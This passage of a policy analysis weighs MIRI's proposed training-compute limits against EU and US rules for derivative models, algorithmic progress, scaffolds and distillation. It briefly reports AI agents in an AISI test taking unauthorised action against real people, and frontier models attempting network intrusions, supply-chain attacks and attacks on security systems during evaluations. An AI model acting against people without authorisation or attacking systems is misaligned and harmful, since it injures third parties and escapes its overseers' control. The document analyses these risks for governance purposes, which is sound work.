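The hammer comparison also assumes that a person decides to do the harm, which was not the case in several of the incidents of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in one of the institute's own tests, run with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. A law on uses could hold the operator responsible, which would encourage care, but it would usually apply after the damage was done. That is acceptable for fraud but much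 less so for a disaster whose victims no court could compensate.

### Have the models of 2026 become too dangerous to run freely?

Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to be run only if none of them can cause a catastrophe merely by running. They warn that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training, so they want to stop training before a model that dangerous exists.

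OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the best evidence that an existing model already has dangerous capabilities. The company says Astra is its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, it found a way to take control of a computer through a hardened web browser when the browser opened a single file.

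AISI's results support this. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. It tried to find out with Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, in all 12. Sol never solved it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

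There are also good reasons to doubt that Astra could cause a catastrophe. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the models:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards.
- No security staff were watching the network.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

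Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

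Whether existing models could cause a catastrophe depends largely on how the word is defined. SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A model that can break into company networks for a few hundred dollars could plausibly help someone cause that much damage. But MIRI mainly fears human extinction, and none of these tests suggests that Astra or Mythos could cause that.

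MIRI's condition also covers models that can substantially automate AI research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei maintains that models cannot yet build their successors without people. Even so, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one.

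The developers no longer treat their strongest models as safe to run without restrictions. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. These safeguards control inference by filtering out hacking requests, monitoring the model whenever it uses tools, and limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. After the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A use-only policy that began at the end of 2026 would therefore need to require such controls for the strongest closed models, or it would permit more than their developers do.

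An earlier cutoff date would not remove the need for controls. The model Sol could not break into Zero Energy, but it attacked the surrounding security systems in more than half of OpenAI's tests.

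## When does changing an existing model count as making a new one?

A cutoff date protects only models that already exist, but people usually compress those models, combine them or train them further. A use-only policy therefore needs a rule for when a derivative model, made by changing or combining the weights of earlier models, counts as a new one. The European Union and the United States have both written such rules for other purposes, and their rules differ sharply from MIRI's.

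### Prompting, retrieval and quantisation

Prompting does not change the model. A user can put instructions or dozens of worked examples into the prompt, and the model will follow them until the conversation ends. Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier sections.

Retrieval is automated prompting, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and inserts them into the prompt. A hospital can use it to have an old model answer from this year's clinical guidelines. Retrieval adds knowledge more than skill, and takes little more computation than a longer prompt. MIRI's draft doesn't restrict prompting or retrieval, but lawyers sometimes define a derivative more broadly. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of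 Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the possible derivative works of an open-weight model include its outputs and even what it learns from examples in a prompt. A use-only policy that borrowed this definition from licensing law would restrict ordinary use.

Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. This changes nearly every number in the file, but it adds no ability and usually makes the model slightly less capable. GPTQ, a common method from 2022, compresses a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one chip. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with most of its weights already stored in about four bits each, so that all 117 billion fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

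Compression matters to the policy because it changes who can run a model. The trillion-weight model would otherwise need 25 H100s and a declared facility under the MIRI draft, but at four bits per weight it fits on seven, and a firm could run it in its own office. Some quantisation might count as training under the draft, because Scher and colleagues include any process that optimizes a model's parameters by a search or learning method, and the better quantisation programs adjust the weights to reduce rounding errors. The computation is far too small to need reporting. However, a compressed copy would count as a new model under a law based only on whether the weights had changed.

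### Merging

Two models with the same internal layout, usually descendants of one pre-trained model, can be merged by averaging their weights. For two models with 70 billion weights each, this takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about as much arithmetic as generating a single token with one of them.

Merging can improve performance greatly with little computation. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba and colleagues (2025) merged a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics, combining abilities the models had already been trained to have. None of the three scored above 30% on a test of mathematics in Japanese, but the merged model scored 52%. The researchers used a program to try many mixtures and keep the best, which took more computation than averaging the models once but still very little compared with pre-training.

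MIRI's definition probably doesn't cover simple averaging, because it involves no training. Using a program to search for the best mixture probably would count, since the program optimizes the weights, but the run would normally be too small to report.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original ones. In the usual method, called LoRA, the developer adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of original weights, W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A company can keep one copy of the base model and switch adapters for each customer.

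Training an adapter saves much less computation than the adapter's size suggests. The program must still run the text forward through the whole model and trace errors back through it, which takes about 4 operations per weight for each token. Full fine-tuning takes about 6 because it also computes changes to the weights that adapter training leaves frozen. Training an adapter for our model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for full fine-tuning.

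Adapters are also about as effective as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that even the thinnest possible adapters matched it in reinforcement learning. A law that exempted adapters because they leave the original file unchanged would exempt most of what fine-tuning can do.

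Full fine-tuning can make a model much more capable with very little computation, at least on some tasks. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a stronger model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 27% to 50%.

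At full rated speed, those chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba had pre-trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb, so the extra training used less than a hundred-thousandth as much compute. The test has only 30 questions, and the fine-tuning probably drew out mathematical ability that the model had already gained in pre-training. Neither caveat would reassure a regulator much, because what the public can do with a model depends on the ability that people can draw out of it.

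### Large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take far more computation than the fine-tuning runs above, mostly to generate the model's attempts. For example, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it trained its existing V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, on 512 chips for about 198 hours. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 78% of problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 16% at the start of that training.

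The chips would have performed about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at half their rated speed. That is 6% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3 and almost twice MIRI's limit on post-training. Reinforcement learning often runs less efficiently, so the true figure may be closer to the limit. Still, a run of this kind is about the size at which MIRI would begin to forbid changes to existing models.

Developers have since used much more computation for post-training. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". When post-training takes as much computation as pre-training, it makes little sense to treat the finished model as a slightly modified version of an old one.

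### Models that learn while people use them

Some researchers are building models that update their own weights while in use, which removes the boundary between inference and training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train an adapter on them. Without seeing the passage again, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. The method was slow, and the model tended to forget earlier material as it learned more.

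Under MIRI's definition, every such update is a training run, and whether the runs break the limit depends on how the law counts them. If our 70-billion-weight model trained on everything it read or wrote, it would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP after about 240 billion tokens. A personal copy that handled 1,000 tokens a day would take about 650,000 years to get there. A single shared model that learned from 700 million users at that rate would take about eight hours. A law would have to specify the period over which updates add up and whether separate copies count as one model.

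### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops it and places it on the market. A recital to the Act notes that fine-tuning such a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission treats extra training as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

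The limit is a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more computation for a larger model. Under a fixed limit in FLOP, the owner of a small model could rebuild it several times over, while the owner of a large one could barely adjust it. The Commission admits that few modifications now reach one third and presents the test as forward-looking. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full safety duties for the modified model.

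If someone who modifies a model can't reasonably estimate how much computation went into training it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A developer who keeps training details secret can therefore change the legal status of somebody else's fine-tuning. Incomplete documentation is common. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that developers seldom disclose in any standard way which other models shaped theirs.

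No such test applies to the original developer, whose further training never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. Under the preliminary version, a developer's own modification would have counted as a distinct model once it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. In the final version, the Commission reasons that developers distil, compress and merge their models so continuously that nobody can say where one ends and the next begins.

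This works for the Act, because the developer has duties throughout the model's life, however often it retrains the model. But it would defeat the purpose of a use-only policy, because OpenAI could take a model from before the cutoff date, put it through a reinforcement learning run larger than its pre-training run, and sell the result as the same existing model. MIRI avoids this by counting all further training of an old model as post-training, whoever does it.

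The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service, the developer would often still control the weights, and the customer's version would then remain part of the old model.

Whether a merged model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on how its computation is counted. When a developer combines two models, the European Commission adds the computation spent on both. Two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Averaging their weights takes almost no work, but the resulting model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the threshold. If both models descend from the same pre-trained model, the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether the shared pre-training counts once or twice.

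There is also a gap for chains of small changes. If each company measures the computation it adds against the model it received, three companies in a row could each add 30%, bringing the total to more than double the original, without any of them becoming a provider. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because it limits each post-training run but doesn't specify whether successive runs count together toward the limit.

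### Earlier models and open-source models in EU law

The EU also has a cutoff date, but it delays duties for older models, whereas the cutoff in a use-only policy would permit their use. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain an old model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they disclose and justify not doing so. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, so the later deadline also covers new versions that the developer builds on an old pre-training run.

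The Act also relieves providers of openly released models of some paperwork. They need not write technical documentation for regulators and customers or, if they are based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly:

- The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does an extra licence for companies with very many users.
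- The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
- The developer may not charge for the model, directly or through advertising on the only site that hosts it.
- The model must not carry systemic risk.

An open-weight model can therefore fail to qualify as open source. Chae and colleagues examined 500 models and found that 61% had permissive licences, such as Apache and MIT, which are the licences most likely to qualify. The exemption doesn't depend on a model's age, so someone who publishes a new model next year can claim it on the same terms.

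These rules were still in place in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same 2027 deadline after the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Who counts as the maker of a modified model remains unsettled. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance under which a modifier's duties may also depend on how much operational control it has.

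### The US AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It did not restrict training. According to a law firm summary on Mondaq, the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and any later fine-tuning counted toward the total. The government believed that no existing model had reached that threshold.

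Three exemptions depended on open weights. The rule didn't apply to published weights. It also exempted a closed model that a company had built from published weights, provided the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original, whichever was higher. Finally, it exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one, as measured by training computation.

The last of these raised the threshold automatically. If a company anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model between 10²⁶ and that figure would have become free to export. This makes sense for export control, since there is little point in withholding a model weaker than one that foreigners can download. But because the rule was based only on computation, a developer could have freed much better closed models from control by publishing a huge, badly trained one.

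Under a use-only policy, the same exemption would do much more harm, because one publisher who ignored the limit would raise it for everyone else.

The government never enforced the rule, and on 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule rescinding it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rescission would take effect only on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. The new rule concentrates on chips. It would require a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

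### One training run under three sets of rules

Suppose a company downloads gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and trains it for another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This would cost about $200,000 by MIRI's estimate of prices, and would use roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero.

| Rule | Limit for this run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Forbidden, at twice the limit |
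| EU guidelines, original computation known | One third of the original, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, and the company does not become a provider |
| EU guidelines, original computation unknown | One third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Allowed, but the company becomes a provider |
| EU guidelines, if OpenAI did the training | None | Allowed, as part of the same model |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations in total | Free to export |

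The run adds 4% to the original computation. Public estimates of gpt-oss-120b's training computation exist, so the ordinary one-third test would apply. If OpenAI had kept its training secret and nobody could estimate the figure, the limit would be 50 times lower and the company would have to document its changes. Under the Diffusion Rule, the company could have added nearly 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 19 times what OpenAI used to train the original model, before the total reached 10²⁶ and the rule applied.

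The rules differ partly because they have different purposes. An EU company that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork, so the Commission can set a lenient one. MIRI would rather stop many harmless training runs than miss a dangerous one.

MIRI's limit allows gpt-oss-120b more further training than its size suggests, because the model uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. By the rule of thumb, 10²³ FLOP would train it on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. That is nearly 14 times as many as for our 70-billion-weight model, which uses all its weights for every token. A developer who wanted room for later changes would be wise to build a model that uses only a small share of its weights per token before the cutoff date.

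### Why computation misjudges small runs, and what could replace it

Legislators use computation because a developer can estimate it before starting. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% in either direction, and calls the measure "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Measuring computation sometimes makes harmless work look important. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the Commission's computation threshold for a general-purpose model, so the guidelines have to exclude it separately.

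Supporters of a training limit worry more about the opposite error, in which a small run that greatly improves a model escapes the limit. Pre-training gives a model general abilities, and a small amount of well-chosen data can then direct them at a task. The *s1* run used about 1/400 of the computation that would require even a report under the MIRI draft, yet it nearly doubled the model's score. Lowering the threshold would not help, because fine-tuning our 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens of a law firm's files takes a similar amount of computation, and no compute threshold could reliably separate the two runs.

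Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they doubt that anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it. Any capability test would therefore have to happen during or after training. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, their draft would let the technical body demand copies of the model at intermediate stages and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. Developers could use only training methods on an approved list in these runs.

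Such a test needs a list of the abilities that matter, a level for each, agreed in advance, and a fair comparison with the original model. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score from 50% to 57% by making it reason for longer, without changing its weights further. If testers gave the new model more time or better tools than the old one, they would mistake the effect of extra inference for the effect of training.

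Testing every derivative model would be impractical, but regulators could test the original for what others might turn it into. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. The result covers only the methods and budget that OpenAI had in 2025, and people will still be able to download the weights long after methods improve and budgets grow.

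Better evidence about small runs would have to come from the training data. A thousand worked solutions to hard mathematics problems look different from a law firm's contracts, even if the computation is identical. The MIRI draft gives inspectors access to the data for runs above 10²² FLOP. Extending this access to every small run would mean inspecting the private files of any business that fine-tunes a model.

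## How capable could AI become while the training limit is obeyed?

Developers could obey a limit on training computation and still make AI more capable by improving the software around existing models, finding training methods that need less computation, or training small new models on the answers of larger existing ones. How capable AI could become under the limit depends mostly on how fast training methods improve, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

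### Better software around the same weights

A good scaffold can greatly raise a model's score on a test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran the same weights in two scaffolds on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

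| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Training can't explain the gap, since the weights were identical, and longer reasoning doesn't explain it either. Reasoning usually improved scores in the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with none than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

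OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, but the Standard harness discards it, so part of the gap between the two scores is existing ability that the Standard run didn't reveal. The gap doesn't show that Astra learned anything new between the runs. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a gain of 37 points there doesn't predict a similar gain in drug research or accounting. Astra came so close to the maximum score that the benchmark can't measure how much an even better scaffold might add.

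OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. That is still a very large improvement, and it came with new weights. A freeze on training in August would have prevented that improvement, but anyone could still have tripled Sol's score by changing the two settings.

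A regulator who had tested Astra only in the plain scaffold would have badly underestimated it. Before the cutoff date, testers would need to try each model in the best scaffold available and leave a margin for better scaffolds built later. The model may write part of the scaffold itself. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it wrote route-finding programs for a maze game, added rules for combat and built a tool that checked its predictions against what happened.

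Users can also let a model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would then have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat the same mistakes on a given problem. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is much harder for a medical diagnosis than for a program that either runs or crashes.

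Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. But the MIRI draft's exemption for small clusters would still allow a lot of inference. Sixteen H100s running our 70-billion-weight model at a tenth of their rated speed would generate nearly a billion tokens a day, enough for almost 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

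In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated by what factor a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same benefit as improvements of this kind. For a single technique the answer was usually 5 to 30 times, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. These figures predate models trained to reason at length, but they still give a sense of scale. A technique worth 20 times would let a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP perform, on the tasks it helped with, like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Such techniques matter more now than in 2023, because improvements come increasingly from post-training and from computation spent on answering, according to Bengio and colleagues.

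### How fast training methods improve

The MIRI draft's figure of a 3× yearly fall in the computation needed comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months). Their estimate covers only pre-training. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that it may be much too high, because the study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

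A higher estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

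A small error in k changes this result greatly, because k is in the exponent. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone implies a fall of 4× a year and the third about 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

Aaron Scher, who is listed first on the MIRI draft, got much higher figures in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked up the least computation anyone had used to reach various scores on a widely used index of AI ability, then measured how fast each minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was about 60×. His overall estimate is 20×, with a range from 2× to 200×.

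The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's model. Scher therefore counted models trained on the outputs of others, which the Epoch team had tried to leave out. His choice is better for a use-only policy, because the policy keeps the old models available as teachers. His figures also include gains from post-training, which the 3× estimate excludes. But some of the computation saved in training is used later, when the models are run, because many recent models reason for longer before they answer. Developers may also tune their models to the tests, which would make the savings look larger than they are.

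Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 6× estimate, thought Scher's method was unreliable. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he pointed out that the rates for individual scores ranged from 1.2× to more than 19,000×. He also suspected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama and still got 16× by one method and 44× by the other, and Shah withdrew the second objection. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

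The two then made forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by late September 2026 somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³. Both expected a training run well within MIRI's limit to soon match one that the limit forbids. It is hard to say whose forecast was closer, because many developers keep their training figures secret.

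In Epoch AI's newsletter, a writer who had worked on some of these studies gives a personal best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training combined, with a range of 2× to 50×.

The table shows how many years it would take, at each rate, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match two larger models. One is GPT-4, which outsiders estimate was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times MIRI's limit. OpenAI has never published the figure. The other is a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the most Aguirre's plan would allow. The number of years is ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly rate), where the ratio is 20 for GPT-4 and 1,000 for the larger model.

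| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years to match GPT-4 | Years to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.7 | 1.7 |

These figures assume the rate stays constant and is the same at 10²⁴ FLOP as at other scales. They also assume that whoever trains under the limit knows the best methods and that no law slows research. "Matching" means getting equal test scores, which is not quite the same as being equally useful.

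OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by March 2023, when it released the model, so even at the slowest rate, developers could match it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2025. Scher's data suggest that this became possible earlier. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on his index, and the computation needed to score at least 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, which would have brought it under 10²⁴ FLOP by about August 2024. MIRI's limit therefore wouldn't keep new models below the level of GPT-4, which the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted nobody to exceed. If a treaty began now and a developer finished a model of 10²⁷ FLOP just before the cutoff, others could legally train its equal within about two to six years (last column).

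A cap would still slow progress considerably. On the scale in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year while developers were also using more computation. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 1.05 points, would take three and a half years, compared with just under two at the recent pace. Developers would also start from a lower level of capability. By the same formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 1.2 points less capable than one trained with 10²⁷ using the same methods.

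### Would a cap slow research by itself?

Some evidence suggests that methods would improve more slowly under a cap, even if the law left research alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. With others from the literature added, the total was still less than 100 times.

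Most of the rest seems to have come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the transformer, the 2017 design on which current language models are based. In the team's experiments, it needed 7.9 times less computation than the older design to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If new methods usually work this way, part of the yearly gain that other researchers measured came from developers' growing use of computation. The computation used to train notable models was rising about fourfold a year, and a cap would end that growth.

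There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, which Epoch AI calls heroic. They also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. And MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is not small by the paper's standards, so anyone training at that limit would get nearly all the benefit of the transformer and could lose only the extra benefit of future methods that need larger runs.

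A cap could also slow research by making experiments harder to run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked at 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in pre-training their open models. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

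Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a conclusion that is less worrying for supporters of a cap. They found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and test, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains. The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counted every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% of the computation or 90%. His count also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale and the secret methods of closed companies. On the other hand, researchers short of computation would probably learn to use less of it. The XLab team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), also identifies some advances that don't depend on scale and concludes that models could keep improving even with little computation.

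Experiments are using more computation, so a cap would become more effective over time. The computation used to develop the innovations in Barnett's list rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation that needs any substantial training will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028.

### Using old models as teachers

A developer who wants to distil a chatbot into another model goes through four steps:

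1. Collect a large number of questions in the areas that matter, such as mathematics or programming.
2. Send them to the stronger model, the teacher, and save its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. Throw out the bad answers, which software can often do by checking a result or running a program.
4. Train the weaker model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

If the teacher is an open-weight model, the developer can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen words alone.

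Distillation can save a great deal of training computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training computation. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so a 2025 experiment by DeepSeek is better evidence. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 answers selected with the help of R1, its reasoning model. The student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, that model solved only 47%. Distillation therefore worked better than reinforcement learning, at least at that size.

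A training limit would barely restrict such a run. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a sixth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. This figure excludes the computation that went into the teacher, as do legal thresholds and most efficiency estimates.

Distillation has a ceiling because a student model cannot surpass its teacher by imitation alone. Under a use-only policy, new models would tend to approach the best old ones and then stop improving. Developers can raise the ceiling by combining several teachers, or by having one teacher attempt each problem 100 times and training the student only on the correct solutions. The student then learns to solve on the first attempt problems that the teacher solved only occasionally. This second method works for mathematics and programming,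 where software can check the solutions, but much less well for judgement or taste.

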